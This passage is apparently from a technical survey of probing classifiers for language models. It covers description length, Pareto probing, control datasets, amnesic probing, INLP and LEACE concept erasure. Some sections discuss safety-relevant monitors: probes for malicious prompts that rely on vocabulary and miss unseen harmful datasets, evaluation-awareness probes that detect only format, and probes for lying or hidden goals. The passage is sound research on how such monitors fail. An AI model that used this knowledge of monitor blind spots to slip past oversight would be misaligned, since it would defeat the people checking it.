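Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the labels without a probe would have taken more than 5,000 kilobits. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
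|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

With the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took a much longer code. The random tags are more predictable from this layer because a word's vector fully determines its random tag, while its real part of speech can depend on the sentence. Voita and Titov's conclusion that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right is therefore a little too harsh. The longer code shows that the random tags are also much harder to learn. The variational code kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

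Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers, but didn't change their ranking by code length. Some evidence also links description length to behaviour. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easy to extract, as measured by description length.

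### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, objected that the variational code depends on a prior, which sets which of the probe's weights are treated as likely in advance. Researchers could choose this prior to favour a particular probe. They also backed away from the earlier advice to use the best-scoring probe, because doing so reveals only facts about the sentence.

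Choosing the simplest probe doesn't work either. A very simple probe can use little beyond the identity of the word, so it does best with one-hot vectors, which record only that identity. By that standard, one-hot vectors would contain more grammar than BERT's representations.

The paper's solution is to train many probes and plot their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a curve for each representation. The paper measures complexity in several ways, including the size of a linear probe's weights and how well a probe can memorise training data with shuffled labels. When complexity is measured by weight size, either fastText or one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

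The paper attributes the small differences on part-of-speech tagging to the task itself. In English, looking up each word in a dictionary built from the training data gives the right part of speech 86% of the time, which leaves little for context to add. The differences were larger on dependency parsing, where the probe must work out the structure of a whole sentence. The area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT came first in all five languages except Marathi.

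Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the argument again in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They define ease of extraction by how much information a learner can get from a representation after seeing N labelled examples. This amount starts at zero and, with unlimited examples and a flexible enough probe, reaches the true mutual information with the labels, which is the same for the representation as for the original sentence. The useful evidence is therefore how quickly the amount rises as examples are added. It can also fall below zero. With few examples, probes trained on vectors from BERT and similar models overfitted and predicted English dependency labels worse than if they had ignored the vectors.

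Voita and Titov's online code is also shorter when a probe learns quickly, but its total length keeps growing as researchers add data, so it doesn't converge to a fixed value. Pimentel and Cotterell also found clear differences between representations on parts of speech when they had few examples. They concluded that the task was not too easy after all, and that earlier measures of complexity were too crude.

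### What a failed probe shows

Some early probing studies took low accuracy to suggest that a representation lacks information about a property. The mutual information bound doesn't support this, because it is only a lower bound. If a probe does no better than guessing, it shows only that the representation carries at least zero bits about the property, which is true of every representation.

Two later papers still give special weight to a probe's failure. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, remark that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one when the question is whether a model needs a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, go further, writing that if a probe for some information scores at chance, the model cannot use that information.

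A simple counterexample uses the exclusive-or of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. Suppose one entry in a representation, a, is 1 if a speaker says a vacuum cleaner is in stock and 0 if they say it isn't. Another entry, b, is 1 if the speaker believes it is in stock and 0 if they believe it isn't. The speaker is lying when a and b differ. Suppose also that all four combinations of a and b are equally common.

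| Says it is in stock (a) | Believes it is in stock (b) | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and classifies a case as lying if the score is positive. To classify both lies correctly, w₁ + c and w₂ + c must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, must be positive. To classify both honest cases correctly, c and w₁ + w₂ + c must be negative, but their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no values of w₁, w₂ and c classify all four cases correctly. The best values get three of the four right, but a probe trained to minimise cross-entropy gives every case a probability of 50%. The representation therefore contains zero usable information about lying for a linear probe, even though it completely determines the answer.

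Two hidden units are enough to compute it:

max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

This equals 1 when the speaker is lying and 0 otherwise. A transformer's layers contain non-linear units that can calculate this, so a later layer could compute whether the speaker is lying and change the output accordingly. Elazar and colleagues' remark is therefore wrong as a general rule. It would be safe only if the probe could compute everything that the rest of the model can, and the probes in their paper are linear.

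Ravichander and colleagues' own paper contains a similar case. In one experiment, a network encodes two strings separately and then has to judge whether they begin with the same letter, which the paper notes is equivalent to an exclusive-or. No linear probe on the two concatenated encodings could separate all the matching pairs from the rest, even though that is the network's task.

Their remark about negative results is easier to defend, because they used MLP probes, which can compute an exclusive-or. But a more powerful probe can fail too. If a property is the exclusive-or of 20 features, those features have more than a million possible combinations of values, and knowing 19 of them doesn't help predict the property. A probe trained on 1,600 examples might find no pattern, and encrypted text is a more extreme case.

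A failed probe shows that probes of its kind couldn't learn the property from the available examples. The failure is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere. In the example, linear probes would perfectly identify what the speaker says and what the speaker believes, and fail only to identify whether the speaker is lying. Researchers could conclude that this layer encodes both pieces of information but doesn't combine them in a linearly readable form, though the model might still be able to detect the lie.

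### When a prompt states a goal

If a prompt tells a model to speak as a salesperson who wants to close a sale, the text states the salesperson's goal. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the representation at the last token almost surely identifies the text. Some function of that representation therefore gives the goal, and a strong enough probe with enough examples must be able to find it. The theorem also applies to networks with random weights, so such a probe could find the goal even in a network that has learned nothing about selling.

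The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the model has a goal, or even that it represents the salesperson's goal in a form it can use. The same problem arises if the conversation only implies what the salesperson wants, because a powerful probe could infer it. A small probe that learned from few examples and passed the earlier checks with new wordings and an untrained copy of the model would be better evidence that the model has made the salesperson's goal easy to extract.

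Even a perfect probe can't find a goal that the model pursues in every conversation. The label T would always have the same value, so its entropy H(T) and the mutual information I(T;R) would both be zero. To find such a goal by probing, researchers would also need cases where the goal is absent or different, which might mean comparing different models.

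## Information a model stores but does not need

A probe can pass all the tests described so far and still detect something the model does not need. Ravichander and colleagues checked how often this happens by training models on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probing for that property.

### Control datasets

Ravichander and colleagues used natural language inference, a task in which the model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The standard training set, MultiNLI, has about 393,000 pairs. The researchers made what they call a control dataset by keeping only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this changes the model's own training data. If every sentence is in the past tense, tense can't help the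 model tell a true hypothesis from a false one. The researchers built two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular direct objects.

They trained several sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector, on each control dataset. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of ordinary MultiNLI, where the property varies. The probe was an MLP with 200 hidden units. As in Conneau and colleagues' tense experiment, no word that carried the property appeared in both the probe's training set and its test set. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for one encoder, a BiLSTM. This is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and here its states are averaged into one vector. Guessing would score 50%.

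| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varies in training | Property is constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making the property useless had almost no effect on the probe. The largest drop among the four encoders with pretrained word vectors was 2.6 points.

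The word vectors mattered much more. The pretrained ones came from GloVe, which learned them from other text. Starting from random vectors instead lowered the tense probe's accuracy by about 19 points, so well over half of its advantage over guessing came from GloVe. Crediting the inference task with the 82.9% would therefore be mostly wrong. But even the encoders that started from random vectors stored some information about tense, and they stored about as much when tense was useless for the task as when it was useful.

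The control datasets are imperfect because the researchers sorted the sentences with a parser and some simple rules, which agreed with the standard probing dataset's tense labels on about 89% of sentences. Some present-tense sentences probably remained, so tense may have been slightly useful after all.

### A letter inserted at random

A synthetic experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. It uses the task from the previous section, in which a network judges whether two strings begin with the same letter. The strings consist of a's and b's, and the researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a random half of them, so the c has nothing to do with the answer. A BiLSTM with 200 units learned the task perfectly. A probe trained on the network's vectors for the strings was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained a c, compared with 50.2% for always guessing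 the more common answer.

When the researchers varied the size of the BiLSTM's representation from 10 to 600 units, the smaller networks did the task about equally well but stored less information about the letter c. A large network can evidently keep this information without doing worse at its task, so training does little to remove it. Varying the size of the probe had no consistent effect.

They also tried to remove the letter by training the network to defeat a second classifier, which was trained to detect it. That classifier ended up no better than guessing. But at all six strengths of this training they tried, a new probe trained afterwards found the letter in 94.5% to 100% of cases, more often than before.

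Image networks show a similar pattern. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained networks to classify one feature of an image, such as shape, while another, such as texture, was irrelevant. Probes identified the irrelevant feature less accurately than in an untrained network, but still above chance. Training had weakened this information, which was already available from the input, without removing it.

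### When does a language model not need something?

These results show that a probe's accuracy can't reveal whether a model's task requires a property, since accuracy is about the same either way. The encoders trained on ordinary MultiNLI might have relied on tense heavily or not at all, so the results don't show that inference models ignore tense when it is useful.

It is less clear how to apply the argument to current language models. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work, but the training task is a larger difficulty. An inference model chooses among three answers, so researchers can ask whether tense helps it choose. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of a text helps with some prediction. For example, tense helps predict the next verb, and a speaker's wish to sell something helps predict the next sentence. To run the same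 control for tense, researchers would have to train a language model on text with only one tense, which would produce a different model from the one they wanted to understand.

We can still ask the narrower question of whether the model needs the information for a particular output. Suppose a customer asks how long the vacuum cleaner's cord is, and the model gives the same one-line answer whether its prompt describes a salesperson or an adviser. The role doesn't affect this reply, but the model may still encode it, because the prompt is part of the text and the role could matter later in the conversation. If the probe also scores 96% on such conversations, its score doesn't show when the role affects what the model writes.

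### Evidence that ease of extraction matters

Ease of extraction can still help predict what a model will rely on. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Yet after BERT is fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) with the MultiNLI dataset, it concludes from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, apparently because the two sentences share all their words.

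Their explanation is that a model relies on whichever useful feature is easier to extract, unless the training data contain enough evidence against it. To test this, they trained models on data with a target feature that always determines the right answer and a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. In one case, the model had to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences with only the spurious feature, making up from 0 to 50% of the training set, and recorded the lowest percentage at which the model classified almost every test sentence correctly.

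They measured ease of extraction by description length, where a shorter code means an easier feature, and compared the two features by a ratio:

relative ease of the target = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

Across 20 pairs of features, models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models often learned the right rule even if the training data contained no counterexamples.

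Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same tendency when GPT-2 learned from rewards instead of labelled answers. They rewarded it for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had the target feature, and a negative one otherwise. The harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it stopped following the spurious feature. The experiments used small models and only one pair of competing features at a time, but they suggest that the agent trained in mazes where every door is red will learn to seek red things if redness is easier to extract than being a door.

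These findings are compatible with the results from the control datasets. Lovering and colleagues studied which of two useful features a model adopts during further training, while Ravichander and colleagues studied whether a finished model still stores a feature that was never useful. Ease of extraction is therefore better evidence of what a model is likely to learn to use than of what it uses now.

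The correlations are also weaker evidence about ordinary probes than they appear. Lovering and colleagues let all the models' weights change, rather than freezing them, when they measured description length. They were therefore measuring how quickly the whole model could learn to detect a feature, and it is not very surprising that this predicts what the model learns in fine-tuning. They also note that they haven't shown the relationship to be causal.

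How strongly a model represents a feature can also be a misleading guide to how much the model depends on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for about 5%. A researcher who looked only for the strongest signals would have missed the complicated feature, even though the network depended on it.

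### A label and its correlates

A probe may also detect something other than the property the researchers named. The salesperson probe, for example, might rely on the word "salesperson". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a successful probe for grammatical categories can mislead if researchers don't control for features correlated with those categories.

Probes that detect malicious prompts are a well-studied example. Several groups had reported that simple classifiers could use a model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two collections of dangerous requests. The probes correctly classified 98.8% to 100% of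 new prompts from the same sources, but detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two harmful collections not used in training. They did better on an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts (79% to 95%), but a probe that labels most unfamiliar prompts harmless would also score well on that set.

Wang and colleagues then looked for what the probes had learned:

- They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases and never see the model's activations. On familiar data these scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.
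- They had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as malicious.
- When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless versions, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100%.
- On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

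The word-count result shows that vocabulary was enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes used it. The rewritten prompts are stronger evidence, though imperfect. GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that resembled the dangerous ones, so some rewrites may be odd sentences that still evoke the original. Together, the tests are good evidence that these probes depended mainly on phrasing and vocabulary.

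When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on the two harmful collections where the probes had failed. The models could therefore make a distinction that the probes did not detect. This resembles Lovering and colleagues' finding in fine-tuned models that if an easy feature and a harder one both fit the training data, the classifier may never learn the harder one.

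More varied training data help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Wang and colleagues had held out two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. On AdvBench, Fomin's probe detected 91% of the prompts. With the same model, theirs had detected 15% or 42%, depending on the training data. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe still detected only 43%.

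Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the same activations, so shortcuts were available. But performance barely changed when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to be such shortcuts, and the paper does not claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction to the end of each prompt, asking the model to classify the input. This improved the AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 0.04. Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", without saying what the labels meant, helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

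### Separating the label from the format

If researchers know what a label is confounded with, they can vary the two independently. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts, which also differ in format. Devbunova added user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test, which look like ordinary conversation. The table shows the percentage of each group that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

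| Prompts | Source | Format | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | Conversational | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User prompts | User | Conversational | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user prompts | User | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

As far as the table shows, the probe with the usual training had learned to recognise only the format. Devbunova's conclusion that training on all four groups lets the probe learn the underlying concept is doubtful, because the test prompts came from the same four groups and the probe could have learned to recognise each group. It also classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are collections for testing models.

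The salesperson probe has several confounds. The sales prompts probably contain words like "deal" and "close", have a livelier tone, and are phrased as orders ("persuade the customer"), while the adviser prompts describe a service ("help the customer decide"). Any of these differences could produce the 96% accuracy. A word-count classifier trained on the prompts would probably do just as well, and it would be an easy first check.

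The researchers could separate the aim from its correlates by writing prompts for every combination of aim, vocabulary, tone and form of instruction, which makes 16 kinds of prompt if each has two values. One would describe a soft-spoken, patient salesperson who wants every customer to buy a vacuum cleaner. Another would describe an excitable adviser who loves the product but doesn't care whether anybody buys it. If a probe trained on the original prompts classifies the excitable adviser as a salesperson, it has learned to detect tone rather than the aim.

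The researchers could then train a new probe on a balanced set of these prompts, in which vocabulary, tone and form of instruction no longer predict the aim. They should test it on prompts by writers whose work wasn't in the training set, because balancing removes only the confounds that someone thought of. Even the word "not" has caused this problem for truth probes, some of which worked on plain statements but failed on negated ones.

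## Removing a property to test whether the model uses it

A probe's score can't show whether a model uses a property, so Elazar and colleagues proposed deleting the property from the representation and checking whether the model then performs its task worse. The aim of this method, which they call amnesic probing, is to find out what the model would have predicted without the property.

Let h(x) be the model's representation of an input x, and let c be the part of the model that turns h(x) into a prediction, so the normal output is c(h(x)). In amnesic probing, researchers remove a property Z from h(x), feed the result to c without changing the model's weights, and compare the new output with the normal one. If the predictions get worse, the model probably used Z. If they hardly change, Elazar and colleagues conclude that Z contributes little to how the model does the task. Both inferences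 assume that the removal deletes all of Z and nothing else, and most of the later debate is about that assumption.

### Iterative nullspace projection

For the removal, they used a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to take information such as gender out of word vectors. For a property with two values, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) works as follows:

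1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector w, and it classifies each representation by its component along w.
2. Subtract that component from every representation by multiplying by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). Every projected vector now lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that get a score of zero, so the probe can't tell them apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. It often succeeds, because several directions can each carry part of the property.
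4. Project out the new direction as well, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that rate.

If the property has k values, the probe has k rows of weights, and each round can remove up to k directions.

For example, suppose that a representation has two entries. It is (3, 1) when the prompt describes a salesperson and (−1, −3) when it describes an adviser. A probe with w = (1, 1) adds the entries, which gives 4 and −4, and so separates the roles perfectly. The projection matrix is:

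P = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

It moves both representations to the same point, (1, −1), so no further round is needed. The effect on the output depends on which direction the rest of the model uses.

| | Salesperson | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Representation before removal | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| Representation after removal | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Output that adds the entries, before and after | 4, then 0 | −4, then 0 |
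| Output that subtracts the second entry from the first, before and after | 2, then 2 | 2, then 2 |

If the sum determines how pushy the reply is, removing the role makes the two replies equally pushy. If the model uses only the difference, removing the role changes nothing. The probe is perfectly accurate in both cases, but only removing the role shows whether the model uses what the probe found.

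### Results on BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words. In their main experiment the words were visible, as in most probing studies, so BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly. They removed six grammatical properties from its last layer, one at a time.

Almost any change to a representation can make a model worse, so the experiment includes two controls. The random-direction control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage as the real removal, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. The restoration control attaches the correct label, encoded as 32 learned numbers, to each damaged vector and retrains the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

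| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal | Words, after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
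| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse part of speech, which distinguishes only broad categories such as noun and verb, passes both controls. Removing it cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal cut it only to 89.7%, and restoring the labels repaired the damage. (Restoration can exceed 94% because the extra labels and retraining help even with undamaged vectors.)

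The errors are also what one would expect if BERT had lost information about what kind of word to predict. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden words, accuracy fell by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", but only 9 on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

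Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. Probes found them with about 85% accuracy, yet removing them from the last layer did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. When words were masked, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower it, so BERT may use them in earlier layers and still encode them in the last one.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties (rank correlation 0.085). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their measure of importance also puts the properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. Subtracting the damage done by random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still compatible with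 chance. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee use, but six properties are too few to show that accuracy and importance are unrelated.

### The dependency result

Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy more than removing any other property in the table, but it gives the weakest evidence that BERT uses the property removed. The removal took out 738 directions, leaving only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. It lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so only about five points could be due to the loss of the labels. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal must have taken unrelated features too. When the words were hidden, both removals left accuracy at 4.67%.

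The random control may also have removed more dimensions than the real removal did. In a later replication with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) found that removing 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425, apparently because many of the directions overlapped. Random directions hardly ever overlap completely, so removing 738 of them removes 738 dimensions.

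The original experiment therefore doesn't support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency labels are important for predicting words. It doesn't show that BERT ignores them either, since an experiment that destroys most of the representation can't isolate the effect of one property. Settling the question required removing less of the representation.

### Correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP has a more basic problem than the number of directions it removes. INLP relies on a probe to find the property, and they prove that a probe can use other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

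In the two-entry example, suppose the first entry measures the aim of selling and the second measures how lively the speaker's tone is. The first entry is positive for every salesperson and negative for every adviser, so a probe could separate them using that entry alone. But suppose the training examples closest to the boundary are a lively salesperson at (1, 1) and a calm adviser at (−1, −1). A boundary that ignores tone is 1 unit from each of these points, while one that weights both entries equally is 1.41 units away. Standard training methods favour the wider margin, so the probe learns w = (1, 1) and uses tone as well.

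Projecting out this direction moves the salesperson from (3, 1) to (1, −1), which changes the tone from lively to calm. If the model's reply depends only on tone, the reply will still change, and amnesic probing will wrongly suggest that the model uses the aim of selling.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this error with classifiers that had no reason to use the property. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so those words could not help it. They then used INLP to remove negation. If negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, the classifier ended up guessing at random. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy when INLP removed the author's gender or race. In a synthetic task, stopping INLP early made the classifier depend on the unwanted property more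 than it had before.

The random-direction control can't detect this error, since random directions have no special connection to tone. The restoration control may miss it too, because if most salespeople are lively, giving the model the role label also gives it a good estimate of the tone.

The proof shows that the error can occur, but not that it explains the results on BERT. The contradiction classifier did not collapse when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the removal data, so researchers can reduce the risk by balancing that data. They can also test whether the removal harms performance on a task that doesn't need the property. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) removed grammatical information from translation models and found that their representations still supported word-by-word translation almost as well as before.

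### Smaller removals and the 2025 replication

INLP often removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the classes share one average, the probe can therefore do no better than giving every example the same prediction.

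To remove a property, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest possible average squared change among all linear edits:

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the representations. The matrix A rescales the vectors so they vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and A⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a property with two values.

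When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for coarse part of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses this information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original experiment more fully. They compared INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, a simpler method from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022). Mean projection finds the difference between each class's average vector and the average of the other classes, then removes all these differences at once. The table shows word prediction accuracy, in per cent, after the real removal and after random removal. Accuracy without any removal was 94.1%.

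| Method | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions. The random control for dependency labels removed 779 directions, more than the number of entries in each vector, so presumably nothing was left. The more precise methods gave clearer results. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 or 15 points, while removing as many random directions barely affected it. Restoring the labels after LEACE brought accuracy to 96.6%.

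BERT therefore seems to use information about dependency labels, but removing it has a much smaller effect than the original 87 points. The effect of removing coarse part of speech also shrinks, from 32 points in the original experiment to 4 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so those results remain untested with the newer methods.

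The smaller removals still need a random control that changes the vectors by the same amount. When words were hidden from the model, the vectors' average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.89 after LEACE removed dependency labels and 0.97 after random removal, so LEACE changed the vectors more than the control did. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead compares LEACE with random removals matched for energy, a measure of the size of the change. LEACE also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If salespeople are livelier than advisers on average, the two groups' average vectors differ in tone as well as aim, and LEACE has to remove both differences.

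Researchers can make the test stricter by predicting a specific change in the output. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies models that read about objects being put into boxes and taken out. The researchers suspected that the models mark a removed object with a tag, so they erased the tag and checked whether the object reappeared in the model's answer while the other objects stayed the same. General damage to the model would be unlikely to bring back the removed object and leave the others unchanged.

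### Traces that survive removal

Linear removal can also delete too little. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP probe could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy. Linear removal also guarantees only that a linear probe fails across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe might still recover gender among nurses alone.

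If a model does just as well after a property is removed, it may have rebuilt the property in later layers rather than done without it. This is less of a concern at the last layer, where little computation remains, than at earlier ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. In a more extreme case, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of how spread out an object looks. After the next attention step, in which the model combines information from different positions, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in this measure, compared with 91.2% without the removal.

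Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They measured how many bits per byte a language model needs to predict text, where fewer is better. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised this number from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removal left it at 0.69. All seven models they tested got much worse, which they consider strong evidence that language models rely on part-of-speech information.

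But some of the damage must have another cause. For Pythia 12B the figure rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while predicting each token from its overall frequency, without any context, would give 2.66. A model that had lost only its information about part of speech should not do worse than that. Scrubbing probably also gave the model's later layers vectors unlike any they had received in training.

Nonlinear methods can remove more, but they have drawbacks. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a property became harder to recover as the researchers kept fewer dimensions, which raises the problem of the dependency test again. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes existing methods as either linear with proofs or nonlinear and stronger but with few guarantees. It offers a method whose guarantees hold under stated conditions. Belrose and colleagues suspect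 that no practical general solution exists, because a property could be encoded in a form as hard to read as encrypted text.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They removed grammatical number from BERT's last layer, then used separate probes to check whether number was gone and whether other information was intact. On scales from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving other information. The completeness score may be low partly because the checking probes were never trained on vectors without number. English sentences could not have supplied such vectors, because their subjects are always singular or plural.

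### Retraining the model to forget

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, remove a property by training a second copy of BERT to forget it. They want to know how much a concept, such as the gender of the person in a text, affects a classifier built on BERT. They continue BERT's original training with two additions:

L = L_BERT + L_control − λL_concept

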